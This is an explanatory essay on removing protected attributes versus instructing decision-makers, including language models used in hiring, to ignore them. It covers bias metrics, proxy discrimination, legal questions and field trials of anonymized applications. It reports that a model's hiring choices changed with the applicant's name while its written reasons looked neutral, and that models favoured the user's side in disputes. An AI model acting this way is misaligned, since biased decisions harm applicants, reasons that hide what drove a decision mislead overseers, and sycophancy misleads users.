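# Removing Information or Instructing AI to Ignore It: Two Ways to Keep Decisions Free of Bias

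## Removing information and telling a system to ignore it

One way to keep a decision free of bias is input redaction, which means removing or masking information, such as a name or gender, before the decision-maker sees the case. Examiners do this when they mark unnamed scripts. Another is instructed disregard, which means leaving the information in view and telling the decision-maker not to use it, as a judge does when telling a jury to disregard a remark. Employers, lenders and universities face the same choice when they hand part of a decision to AI, particularly a language model.

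A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of writing, that takes in text and produces text in reply. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that such a model can rate job applicants from general instructions alone, with no past ratings to learn from. The text that a user gives the model is called the prompt. In résumé screening, the prompt typically contains a description of the task, the job advertisement and the résumé, and the model replies with a score or a yes or no.

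Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, published one such case in full. They gave Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the résumé of an IT specialist with about 20 years of experience, a degree in electrical engineering and a military background. The prompt described a job at Meta with more than 200 applicants and 20 interview places. The model saw two copies of the résumé, one for Tamika Williams (she/her) and one for Todd Baker (he/him), which differed only in the names, pronouns and matching email addresses. It recommended interviewing Williams and recommended against interviewing Baker. The model's written reasoning mentioned neither race nor gender. It described Williams's government experience as transferable but counted the same experience against Baker.

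A single pair like this could differ by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. But Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés in this setting on which the decision changed with the name, and Black and female candidates had interview rates 10 to 11% higher overall. All of their prompts included some instruction against bias.

Here is how the two strategies would treat the Williams résumé. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested the instruction in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*.

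| Part of the prompt | Input redaction | Instructed disregard |
|---|---|---|
| Name and pronouns | "Applicant" | Tamika Williams (she/her) |
| Email | removed | tamika.williams |
| Work history | IT specialist, 2004 to present | IT specialist, 2004 to present |
| Added instruction | none | "Please IGNORE all gender and race information" |

An instruction to ignore a name is just more text in the same prompt as the name. No part of the software stops the name from affecting the answer.

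### What each strategy needs

Before anything can be redacted, somebody has to decide which words reveal a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law or the institution forbids using as a basis for a decision. Reasonable people disagree about which words to remove. Gaebler and colleagues removed college names from real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, because a historically Black college or a women's college can signal race or gender. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes a CV sorter in use at a Dutch platform for academic vacancies. The sorter leaves institutions in because they help show how relevant a candidate is.

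A person can remove information by hand, as Gaebler's team did for addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. A program is faster but misses some details. The Dutch sorter searches for patterns, such as the shape of a phone number, and uses named entity recognition, a technique for spotting the names of people and places in text. On 300 synthetic CVs it removed every email address, 87.9% of phone numbers and 96.6% of surnames. The surname figure had been 92.3% until the team noticed that the program detected no name at all when there was a middle initial, as in "Ada K. Lovelace".

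A model can also redact the case itself. In self-blinding, it sends the redacted version to a fresh copy of itself, which has never seen the original, and uses that copy's answer. Christian and Mazor gave two models a tool for doing this and told them to ignore race and gender. When GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, used the tool, it never explicitly mentioned either attribute, but it left a gendered pronoun in 33% of its messages. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, left one in 78% of its messages.

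A leftover pronoun is a residual cue, which is anything in a redacted document that lets a reader infer a protected attribute. Many residual cues come from information kept deliberately. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) points to languages, hobbies, volunteering and extracurricular activities, which employers usually keep because they describe the candidate. Redaction can therefore fail even when the program removes everything on its list.

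Telling a system to ignore race requires no such list, because the instruction in principle covers the name, the college and the hobby alike. But the decision-maker has to be able to comply, which is hard because it must work out what it would have decided without a fact it already has. Compliance is also hard to check. Anyone can search a redacted file for remaining names, but the only sure way to tell whether a model has followed the instruction is to examine its decisions, since its stated reasons can look neutral, as the Williams and Baker case shows.

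### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means deciding differently because of a protected attribute, such as turning Todd Baker down because he is a white man. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule produces worse outcomes for one group without sufficient justification. Suppose an employer redacts every name and then rejects anyone with a year's gap in their work history. If this excludes far more women than men, and the gap has little to do with the job, the employer may be liable even though the rule isn't based on sex.

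Both strategies aim at disparate treatment, so neither would fix the rule about gaps. How much that matters legally depends on the field, and in lending it now matters less than it did. On April 22, 2026, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective July 21, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A lender that removes race from its credit card applications therefore faces less risk from federal regulators over the effects of its remaining criteria. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws keep the doctrine for other loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's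 *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, Brad Lipton, a former bureau official, called the change "an open invitation" to large companies to discriminate by race.

### Three measures of bias

Studies of the two strategies use different yardsticks, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

The **difference in selection rates** is the share of one group that gets a favorable decision minus the share of another. *Profile Relevance FAQ's* (2026), from the payroll and human resources company ADP, reports an internal test of a tool that rates how well applicants match a job. Across more than 48,000 résumés, the selection rate was 83.4% for men and 81.2% for women, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. Auditors often divide the lower rate by the higher one instead, which here gives 0.974. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity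 Commission, a ratio of 0.8 or lower is a warning sign.

A gap in decisions between real male and female applicants may not reflect bias, because the two groups may differ in their qualifications. Researchers address this with a paired test, in which they submit the same case twice, changing only the protected attribute or a signal of it, and compare the decisions. Any consistent gap must then come from the attribute or from whatever else the signal conveys.

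**Flip rate.** This is the share of paired tests in which the decision changes. Suppose that researchers submit *n* résumés under a woman's name and again under a man's. Call *b* the number that succeed only under the woman's name and *c* the number that succeed only under the man's. Then:

- difference in selection rates = (*b* − *c*) / *n*
- flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*

The flip rate counts every flip, whereas flips in opposite directions cancel out in the difference between the two names' success rates. If 10 of 100 résumés succeed only under the woman's name and another 10 succeed only under the man's, the difference is zero but the flip rate is 20%. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) does the same for shortlists, adding the number of candidates who move in to the number who move out.

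In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) gave each synthetic résumé eight names that signaled different combinations of race and gender. One language model summarized each version, and another, GPT-4o-mini, scored the candidate's fit for the job from only the summary's evaluative sentence. The scores did not differ significantly between the eight groups, so an ordinary audit would have passed the system. Yet with a pass mark of 6 out of 10, 8.8% of the pairs of names led to opposite decisions on the same résumé. The rate of such flips also varies widely between models. In *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark, changing only demographic cues flipped 9.1% of résumé decisions by Claude 4 and 37% of those by LLaMA-1B, a very small open model.

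Part of any flip rate may be noise unrelated to names. In the summaries that Nghiem and colleagues studied, 72 to 88% of the cases where the wording shifted sharply between names also shifted sharply when the researchers reran the model with the same name. A good paired test therefore includes repeat runs with nothing changed. A flip may also correct a decision that was wrong to begin with, as *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) points out.

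**Distance from the blinded baseline.** The blinded baseline is the decision a system makes when its input omits the protected attribute. Christian and Mazor measured how far models' decisions were from this baseline in 65 scenarios, such as a loan application or a promotion. They wrote eight versions of each scenario, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and a ninth, blinded version that mentioned neither attribute and used "they". For each version they recorded the log-odds of a yes, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of a yes. If the model gives a 50% chance of a yes to the blinded version (log-odds 0) and 80% to a version that mentions race and gender (log-odds 1.39), the distance is 1.39. The average distance was 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. An upward shift of 3.85 would raise a 50% chance of a yes to about 98%.

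Unlike the other two measures, this one detects a system that treats every group alike but differently from how it would treat an applicant of unknown race and gender. The table compares three invented systems that each decide on 100 résumés with a woman's name, with a man's name and with no name. Distance here is the share of the 200 named decisions that differ from the unnamed decision on the same résumé.

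| Invented system | Yes, woman's name | Yes, man's name | Yes, no name | Difference in selection rates | Flip rate | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady preference for women | 60 | 50 | 50 | 10 points | 10% | 5% |
| Erratic | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| Lenient whenever it has a name | 70 | 70 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 20% |

The erratic system accepts 40 résumés under both names, 10 more only under the woman's name and a different 10 only under the man's. In the other two systems, every résumé on the shorter list of accepted résumés is also on the longer one.

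Whether an instruction appears to work can depend on the measure used. In Christian and Mazor's experiments, instructions mostly narrowed the differences between groups, but telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender increased its distance from the blinded baseline from 3.85 to 4.64. Whether that counts as harm depends on how much one trusts the baseline, since a blinded system can still misjudge a candidate or be influenced by remaining cues.

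### Where the two strategies are in use

Some hiring products combine the two methods. Lever's recruitment software anonymizes a résumé before a language model evaluates it, then uses the prompt to tell the model to disregard any sign of race, age, gender, disability or veteran status that the anonymization missed, according to the company's *Talent Fit AI Brief*. ADP relies on leaving information out, and its tool does not extract an applicant's name, address, race or gender. Public-sector recruiters routinely redact names, gender and nationality, according to *Beyond the Name* (2026). Employers also give instructions to people. In its *Resume Screening* guidance, the University of Michigan tells staff who use AI for the task to avoid protected characteristics, and proxies for them, in any evaluation.

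Lenders remove information mainly by not collecting it, because Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgage monitoring.

Universities mostly rely on removal as well. Middlesex University's *Anonymous Marking Policy* (2026) defines anonymous marking as keeping the student's identity from the marker during grading and feedback. York St John University's *Anonymous marking policy* (2026) commits the university to anonymous marking "where possible" for summative work, meaning work that counts towards a result. Often students remove the identifying information themselves. One university's guide, *How is my work marked*, tells them to leave their names and numbers out of the files they submit. The submission software, Turnitin, issues an ID in their place. For written exams, only Student Services can match a candidate number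 to a person.

In autumn 2025, ten UK universities began a year-long pilot of Graide, a platform that drafts marks and feedback for academics to confirm (Times Higher Education, *AI marking trial 'not looking to replace humans'*, 2026). London South Bank University compared several systems on anonymized student work before building its own marking tool on ChatGPT. Jisc's *EduMark AI* (2025) recommends this approach to other universities, starting with five to ten assignments from a course.

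## What theory predicts for each strategy

Computer scientists call the simplest kind of input redaction "fairness through unawareness". A decision rule is unaware of race if race is not among its inputs, so two applicants whose files differ only in race get the same decision. This may not be enough to prevent bias, because other information in the file can be related to race.

Deleting race from the data usually leaves other information that is related to race. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called the deletion approach "fairness through blindness" and objected that other data often contain the deleted fact in another form, which they called redundant encoding. For example, deleting a man's sex and whom he is interested in from his Facebook profile hardly conceals that he is gay, because an informal study had found a way to predict this from the preferences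 of his male friends. A much older example is redlining, in which lenders refuse to serve whole neighborhoods because the residents are poor or people of color. Fagan (2025) describes a lending algorithm that rejects people who attended a particular high school and a promotion algorithm that penalizes paternity leave.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) showed in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that unawareness rules out nothing when the other inputs determine race exactly. Any rule that uses race then has an equivalent that never takes race as an input. Real files rarely determine an attribute exactly, so the practical question is how much bias remains when the other inputs reveal it only in part.

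### How a proxy brings the bias back

Suppose an employer's applicants come from two groups of equal size, and its managers have always scored them on merit but taken 3 points off anyone in group *g*. Postcode *z* equals 1 for 80% of group *g* and 20% of the other group, and merit is unrelated to group or postcode. The employer now deletes group membership from its records and trains a simple statistical model to predict the old scores from merit and postcode.

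Of the applicants with *z* = 1, 80% belong to group *g*, so the managers took an average of 2.4 points off them. They took an average of 0.6 points off applicants with *z* = 0. Only the postcode can account for this difference in the model, so it gets a weight of −1.8. Since 80% of one group and 20% of the other have *z* = 1, the average gap between the groups is 1.8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.08 points, or 36% of the original 3.

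Economists call this omitted-variable bias. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, give the general formula:

- weight on the proxy = *β*₂ + *β*₃ × *α*

Here *β*₂ is what the proxy predicts in its own right, *β*₃ is the effect of the omitted attribute and *α* measures how strongly the proxy predicts the attribute. In the postcode example these are 0, −3 and 0.6, which gives −1.8.

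Removal closed nearly two thirds of the gap, leaving 36%. How much remains depends heavily on how well the proxy predicts a person's group. If the split between postcodes were 90 to 10 instead of 80 to 20, 64% of the gap would remain. With the original split, adding a second proxy as good as the postcode, and unrelated to it within each group, would raise the remaining share from 36% to 53%.

Deleting the postcode too works here, but deleting a proxy can increase discrimination when several proxies work in combination. In a simulation in *Repairing without Retraining* (2019), two variables jointly stood in for the protected attribute, and dropping one of them and refitting the model raised the measured discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%. Deleting everything that correlates with race is also impractical. Yang and Dobbie, who write about risk scores for criminal defendants, argue that nearly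 every input does, and that a model without any of these inputs would predict very little.

### Pope and Sydnor's remedy

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a remedy that looks perverse at first, because it puts the protected attribute back in. It has two steps:

1. Fit the model with the attribute included. In the example, the model now puts −3 on the group and 0 on the postcode, because the postcode explains nothing once the group is known.
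2. When scoring new applicants, enter the average value of the attribute for everyone. Half of the applicants belong to group *g*, so everyone gets 0.5 and loses 1.5 points.

The gap vanishes and the ranking depends only on merit. The table shows how many points each kind of applicant loses, relative to merit.

| Applicant | Past managers | Model refitted without the group | Pope and Sydnor's remedy |
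|---|---|---|---|
| Group *g*, postcode 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Group *g*, postcode 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Other group, postcode 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Other group, postcode 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Average gap between groups | 3 | 1.08 | 0 |

The third row shows a side effect of plain removal. The refitted model takes 2.4 points off applicants whom the managers never penalized, because these applicants live near people whom the managers did penalize.

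Auditors can also test for proxies by fitting the model with and without the protected attribute, as *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes. If the model relies less on a variable once it has the protected attribute, that variable was serving as a proxy. The postcode's weight falls from −1.8 to 0, so the postcode was serving only as a proxy.

Most real variables are partly proxies and partly informative. Yang and Dobbie illustrate this with 100 hypothetical defendants, 50 Black and 50 white, and a model that predicts who will miss a court date. Eighty percent of the Black defendants have a criminal record, compared with 30 percent of the white defendants. A record adds 70.7 percentage points to the predicted risk if the model omits race and 54.1 points if it includes race, so the difference of 16.6 points is a proxy effect. The gap in average predicted risk between Black and white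 defendants is 60 points when the model uses race directly, 35 when it omits race and 27 under Pope and Sydnor's method.

The last 27 points come from the difference in criminal records. Holding race at its average leaves them in place, which is right if the records are accurate. But if the police arrested Black people more readily for the same conduct, the records are biased, and the remedy does not correct that bias.

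### Why redacting a prompt is different

In the postcode example, the bias arises in training. The model learned from old scores with the group missing, so it gave the postcode part of the weight the group would have had. When an employer deletes a name from a prompt, however, the language model has already been trained, so the deletion doesn't change its internal weights. Bias returns only if the model infers the attribute from the remaining text. It can do this without stating a guess, since it may have learned to associate a certain college or hobby with a certain kind of applicant.

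Suppose a language model takes 3 points off anyone it recognizes as a member of group *g*, and the only clue left in the redacted file is the postcode. If the model infers nothing from the postcode, the gap is zero. If it scales the penalty to the probability that the applicant belongs to the group, the gap is 1.08 points, as before. If it treats everyone in postcode 1 as a member, the gap is 1.8 points. The outcome depends on recoverability, meaning how accurately the attribute can be guessed from the redacted document, and on how the model uses its guess. A résumé contains many more clues than a postcode, and researchers have measured how much they reveal.

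But an employer that trains a language model further on its own past hiring decisions, with the names removed, has the same problem as in the postcode example. Deleting a name also doesn't undo its earlier effects on someone's life. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) treats names and languages spoken at home as proxies, and it counts any variable that the protected attribute influences through a proxy as potentially discriminatory. If previous employers rejected an applicant because of her name, her work history is shorter as a result, even after her name is redacted.

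Pope and Sydnor's method has no exact counterpart for a language model, because the model has no single weight on race to hold at its average. A rough substitute is to score each résumé several times under names that suggest different groups and average the scores.

### How removal can do harm

The simulation with joint proxies showed that deleting one proxy can increase discrimination. There are also several broader arguments that removing the protected attribute, or other facts about an applicant, can make decisions worse.

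One of them concerns statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the average of their group. The National Academies give the example of police officers who watch Black people more closely because of average local crime rates. The officers are discriminating in this sense even if the averages are correct. An evaluator has more reason to rely on averages when she knows little about the individual. In the standard economic model, her best estimate of an applicant's ability is

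- estimate = *λ* × (individual evidence) + (1 − *λ*) × (group average)

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the individual evidence. Suppose two applicants both present evidence worth 70 points, and their groups average 60 and 50. With detailed files (*λ* = 0.8) the evaluator puts them at 68 and 66. With thin files (*λ* = 0.3) she puts them at 63 and 56, so the gap between two equally good applicants grows from 2 points to 7.

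Laws that stop employers from seeing criminal records or credit reports raise this worry because they withhold a fact about the individual while leaving race visible. Redacting a name does the reverse, so by this logic it should reduce statistical discrimination. But a cautious redactor who also removes colleges, languages and volunteering takes out a good deal of evidence about the individual, and may make discrimination worse if the reader can still guess the group from what is left.

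An evaluator's beliefs about group averages may also be wrong. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes discrimination based on such beliefs from discrimination based on accurate ones. An earlier version of the paper reports that discrimination based on inaccurate beliefs decreased when evaluators received accurate information. This suggests a third strategy, giving evaluators accurate information about the groups, though it would not help where the averages really do differ.

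Another argument is that the same record can mean different things for different people. A modest test score may reflect more ability in someone who had no coaching than in someone who had plenty. Yang and Dobbie quote the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, who argues that in a society with racial bias, "attending to race will often be necessary" to treat someone as an individual. A reader who doesn't know an applicant's background can't make allowances for it, and economists have suggested that this explains the results of a French trial of anonymized job applications.

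The same point applies to the accuracy of statistical models. Suppose a test understates the ability of a minority, one tenth of all applicants, by 10 points, and both groups have the same spread of scores. A model that doesn't use group membership does best by adding 1 point to everyone's score, which overrates the majority by 1 point and underrates the minority by 9. A model that uses group membership can get both groups right on average. Removing this information therefore causes larger errors for the smaller group, because the majority makes up most of the data.

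In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that a wish for fairness in college admissions should not change how one predicts an applicant's success, only how one uses the prediction, for example by setting different cutoffs for different groups. In their data, including race could improve both equity and efficiency. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, reaches a similar conclusion about lending, using real mortgage applications from the Boston area with simulated defaults. She argues that excluding race can widen disparities between groups, and that excluding a broad set of inputs risks entrenching the disadvantage of people whom lenders have shut out in the past. She would have regulators test the outcomes of lending algorithms instead of restricting their inputs. Such tests also require data on race, and *Race-Aware Algorithms* notes that discarding demographic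 information makes bias harder to detect.

Lipton and colleagues studied methods that use the protected attribute in training to bring groups' selection rates closer together, then withhold it when the model makes decisions. In one simulation, past hiring depended only on experience, which averaged about 5 years for women and about 11 for men. Women also tended to have longer hair. One such method nearly equalized hiring rates by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some less experienced men with long hair.

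Lipton and colleagues then tried the method on about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science, after adding artificial bias against women to the admissions records. The other data in the files predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, of the 43 applicants whom the method moved from admission to rejection, 5 were women whose files looked like men's. Openly setting a separate cutoff for each group gave slightly more equal admission rates at the same accuracy. The researchers also proved that, for any pair of selection rates, separate cutoffs are at least as accurate as any blind rule.

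That result matters less for typical résumé redaction, because employers who delete names usually aren't trying to equalize selection rates. The arguments about thin files and missing context apply much more directly.

### Whether using the attribute is lawful

The main reply to these arguments is that using race, even to help a disadvantaged group, may itself be disparate treatment under the law. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts will probably regard many technical fixes as "algorithmic affirmative action". Courts applying the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies, have increasingly required university admissions to consider applicants individually and forbidden fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose.

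Separate cutoffs are the most vulnerable to this objection, since two people with identical scores can get different decisions because of race. A model that takes race as an input has a similar problem, because it can give different scores to two files that differ only in race. Pope and Sydnor's method avoids this by using race only to fit the model, then assigning everyone the same value for race when calculating scores.

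Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) include models of this type among their possible answers to proxy discrimination, but say that, in a very real sense, the process "explicitly discriminates" in order to prevent discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reply that the law is concerned with treating people differently, which this method avoids. They compare it to the census, which collects data on race without triggering the courts' strictest review. As far as they knew in 2020, nobody was using the method in practice, probably because of the legal risk. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which makes Ho and Xiang's warning more pressing for separate cutoffs and for race as an input. The ruling's implications for a model that uses race only in fitting are less clear.

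Redaction avoids this dispute, which may explain much of its appeal to institutions even where the statistical case for it is weak.

### What it takes to ignore a fact

An instruction to ignore race leaves the information in the file, but if the decision-maker complies perfectly, it leads to the same decision as perfect redaction. It therefore shares the problems of removal: an evaluator who truly ignores an applicant's background can't use it to interpret a modest test score. Instruction has an advantage here only if it permits some uses of a fact and forbids others, for example by telling the evaluator to consider an applicant's circumstances but never to count race against her. Such an instruction is more demanding and brings back the legal questions.

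Even the simple instruction is hard to follow. As Christian and Mazor explain, nobody can stop knowing something on request. A decision-maker who already knows an applicant's race has to estimate the decision she would have made without knowing it, and in practice this means offsetting whatever bias she believes she has. Suppose that knowing the applicant's race shifts her score by *b* points, and that she believes the shift is *b̂* points. She subtracts *b̂*, and the bias that remains is

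- remaining bias = *b* − *b̂*

She sees only the score she gave while knowing the fact, so she has no direct way to check *b̂*. If the fact lowers an applicant's score by 3 points and she thinks it lowers it by 1, she adds back 1 and under-corrects, leaving the score 2 points too low. If she thinks it lowers the score by 5, she adds back 5 and over-corrects, leaving the score 2 points too high. If the fact had no effect on her, correcting for it creates a bias.

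A correction can also be right on average but wrong in every case. Suppose the bias lowers one applicant's score by 1 point and another's by 5, and the evaluator adds 3 points to both. The average bias is now zero, but the first score is 2 points too high and the second is 2 points too low. The difference in selection rates might not reflect these errors at all, but the flip rate could.

The size of the correction is likely to depend on how conspicuous the fact is. A name or a stated race is obvious, but someone who doesn't realize that a hobby has affected her judgment will not correct for it. An instruction meant to cover every cue may therefore lead to over-correction for the obvious ones and no correction for the rest.

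Christian and Mazor found language models erring in both directions. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 at first favored men by 0.67 in log-odds, so if a woman had a 50% chance of a yes, an otherwise identical man had about a 66% chance. When the researchers asked the model to estimate what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, it favored women by 1.95, which would give the man about a 12% chance.

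They also gave the models disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about cleaning, and told them which of the two was the user. GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 higher in log-odds when the position belonged to the user than when it belonged to the other party, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's was 16.10 higher. Every instruction the researchers tried clearly under-corrected Qwen's bias, leaving it above 11. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 showed a bias of 5.94 against the user.

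## Field trials of anonymised job applications

Since 2004, public bodies in Europe, Canada and Australia have run trials that hid applicants' names from human recruiters and compared the results with ordinary review. Minority applicants did better with their names hidden in some trials and worse in others. None of the trials tested an instruction to ignore the names, so they provide direct evidence only about removal.

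For most of them the key figure is the difference in selection rates, or gap, which here is minority applicants' interview rate minus other applicants'. The effect of redaction is then

- effect = gap without names − gap with names

A positive effect means that redaction helped minority applicants relative to other applicants. This can happen even if minority applicants get no more interviews than before, because the gap also narrows when other applicants get fewer.

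### Gothenburg, Nijmegen and Helsinki

The Swedish city of Gothenburg tried anonymous applications from October 2004 to June 2006, mainly to help immigrants get municipal jobs. In *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007) followed 3,529 applicants for 109 openings. Two city districts asked applicants to fill in a form about their education and experience, and managers chose whom to interview from the form alone. Applicants were told on the form not to name their school or university, because this would reveal where many immigrants came from. Managers received the full application only after they had chosen. Some information still leaked, because about 11% of the forms named a place of education and some applicants phoned the manager.

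A third district, Gunnared, hired in the usual way. There, applicants from non-Western countries were 8.9 percentage points less likely to get an interview than Swedish applicants with similar qualifications, and women were 6.0 points less likely than men. In the districts that used the form, non-Western applicants were 0.4 points less likely to get an interview and women were 2.8 points more likely, but neither difference was statistically significant. Redaction therefore appears to have improved the position of both groups by more than 8 points, in a study where only about a fifth of applicants got an interview.

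The results for job offers differed more between the two groups. Women went from 3.8 points behind men under the usual procedure to 2.9 points ahead under the anonymous one. Non-Western applicants were just over 2 points behind under both.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it compares the gap between groups in one place with the gap in another. The city did not choose the districts at random, which weakens the comparison. Both anonymous districts had asked to take part, while Gunnared's personnel office disliked anonymous applications and saw them as an obstacle to its own work on diversity. If Gunnared's managers treated women worse than managers elsewhere did, that would look like an effect of the anonymous form. This is a real concern because, among people who reached an interview, women's chances of an offer relative to men's were 24 points better in the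 anonymous districts, even though the managers there knew everyone's gender by then. Åslund and Nordström Skans advise caution about this figure, since different kinds of applicants may have reached the interview under each procedure.

The Dutch city of Nijmegen ran a similar experiment for six months from August 2006. Bøg and Kranendonk (2011) analyzed its 37 vacancies and 1,200 applicants in *Labor Market Discrimination of Minorities?*. Administrators assigned three departments to redaction and four to ordinary hiring, balancing the two groups by size and share of immigrant staff. The departments had no say in the assignment. In the redaction departments, staff whited out each applicant's name, email address, birthplace, country of origin and nationality. They left the rest of the letter and résumé intact, so a recruiter could still have guessed an applicant's background from the style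 of the letter or the place of residence.

With names visible, 16% of majority applicants and about 9% of minority applicants got an interview. After adjusting for other characteristics, Bøg and Kranendonk estimate that a typical majority applicant had to send about 6 applications to get one interview, and a typical minority applicant about 13. With names whited out, the two groups' chances of getting an interview did not differ detectably.

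On the raw figures, redaction seems to have closed the gap by hurting the majority, whose interview rate was lower in the redacted departments, at 10%, while the minority's rate was about 9% with or without redaction. But the redacted departments also made fewer job offers, 20 to 663 applicants compared with 36 to 537 in the others. Everyone's chances may have been lower there for reasons unrelated to redaction, in which case redaction helped minority applicants by keeping their interview rate from falling.

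Helsinki anonymized hiring for some job titles and not others. Kanninen and Kiviholma, in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, found that this increased the hiring of applicants with foreign-sounding names. To check whether managers had made worse hires, they looked at wages and at how long people stayed in the job, and found no effect on either. Announcing that hiring would be anonymous attracted more applications, but the increase came from women and not from people with foreign-sounding names.

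### France and Australia

France ran the first large randomized trial of anonymous applications, and minority candidates did worse with them. A law of March 2006 required firms with more than 50 employees to anonymize résumés, but the government never issued the regulations to enforce it. In 2009 the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, started a voluntary scheme instead. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary from a network that runs randomized trials of social policies, describes the procedure. Pôle Emploi invited firms of that size that had asked it to screen applicants for a job lasting more than three months, and 62% of them (1,005 firms) accepted. For each vacancy, an agent picked out suitable applicants. A random draw decided whether the firm received their full résumés or versions without name, address, gender, nationality, photograph,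 age, marital status and number of children.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports that participating firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when résumés were anonymous. The researchers defined minority candidates as those who were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighborhood. Among 1,268 applicants for 598 vacancies, minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview when firms saw full résumés and 13 points less likely when they saw anonymous ones. The hiring gap widened by 3.7 points. Firms held as many interviews per vacancy as before, so other candidates got the interviews that minority candidates lost. The Connexion, a newspaper, reported in *Anonymous CVs don't work* that minority candidates' chances of an interview fell from 1 in 10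 to 1 in 22, while everyone else's rose from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6.

The same redacted résumés helped women, although they hurt another group that employers often discriminate against. *Anonymous Job Applications in Europe* (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2012) reports that anonymity raised women's chances of an interview when they were competing with men, though for about half of the vacancies all the candidates were of the same sex. Anonymity also stopped recruiters from favoring people like themselves.

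Redaction also disadvantaged women and minorities in an Australian experiment. In *Going blind to see more clearly*, Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017) asked more than 2,100 public servants in 14 agencies to shortlist 5 of 16 invented candidates for a senior post. They randomly assigned the reviewers to three groups. One saw CVs with numbers instead of names. Another saw the same CVs with men's first names on half and women's on the rest, and the third saw them with the genders swapped, so that Gary Richards became Wendy Richards. This design combines a paired test with a blinded baseline, much as Christian and Mazor did with language models.

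Reviewers were 2.9% more likely to shortlist a CV with a woman's name than the same CV without a name, and 3.2% less likely to shortlist one with a man's name. Because every reviewer had to choose exactly five people, any gain for women meant a loss for men, so the trial cannot show whether reviewers favoured women or were biased against men. Reviewers were also more likely to shortlist minority candidates when names were shown, by 5.8% for men and 8.6% for women. Among the results for individual minority candidates, the largest was a 22.2% increase for an Indigenous woman, and only that one was statistically significant.

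Reviewers varied widely around these averages. Human resources staff were 41.4% more likely to shortlist minority women when they could identify them. Reviewers in some agencies showed no significant preference.

The reviewers knew they were in a study and that nobody would get a job from it, which may have encouraged them to look fair. The results did not change when Hiscox and colleagues excluded the few who seemed to have guessed that the study was about bias. They also surveyed other officials at the same levels and found similar attitudes to diversity, so the volunteers were probably not unusual in that respect.

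### Canada and Germany

The Public Service Commission of Canada's *Anonymized Recruitment Pilot Project* tested redaction on real applications from 2,226 candidates in 27 hiring processes, run by 17 organizations that had volunteered. Two reviewers in each process judged every application separately. The commission randomly chose whether neither, one or both of them would see a redacted version. For half of the applications, one reviewer read the full file and the other read the redacted one, which makes the design close to a paired test.

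Staff in Canada removed much more than was removed in France. They took out names, addresses, citizenship, languages, religion, publications, most place names, and the names of universities and former employers. They left in signs of gender because French grammar makes gender very hard to hide. An official told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (2018) that a woman writes "diplômée" where a man writes "diplômé", and that removing the extra "e" would not help, since its absence also indicates a gender.

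| Share of candidates who passed screening | Visible minorities | All others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full application | 47.3% | 48.7% | −1.4 points |
| Redacted application | 46.0% | 42.0% | +4.0 points |

Redaction hardly changed the pass rate of visible minorities, which fits the commission's conclusion that it brought them no net benefit or disadvantage. But their position relative to other candidates improved by 5.4 points, and relative position is what matters when people compete for a limited number of jobs.

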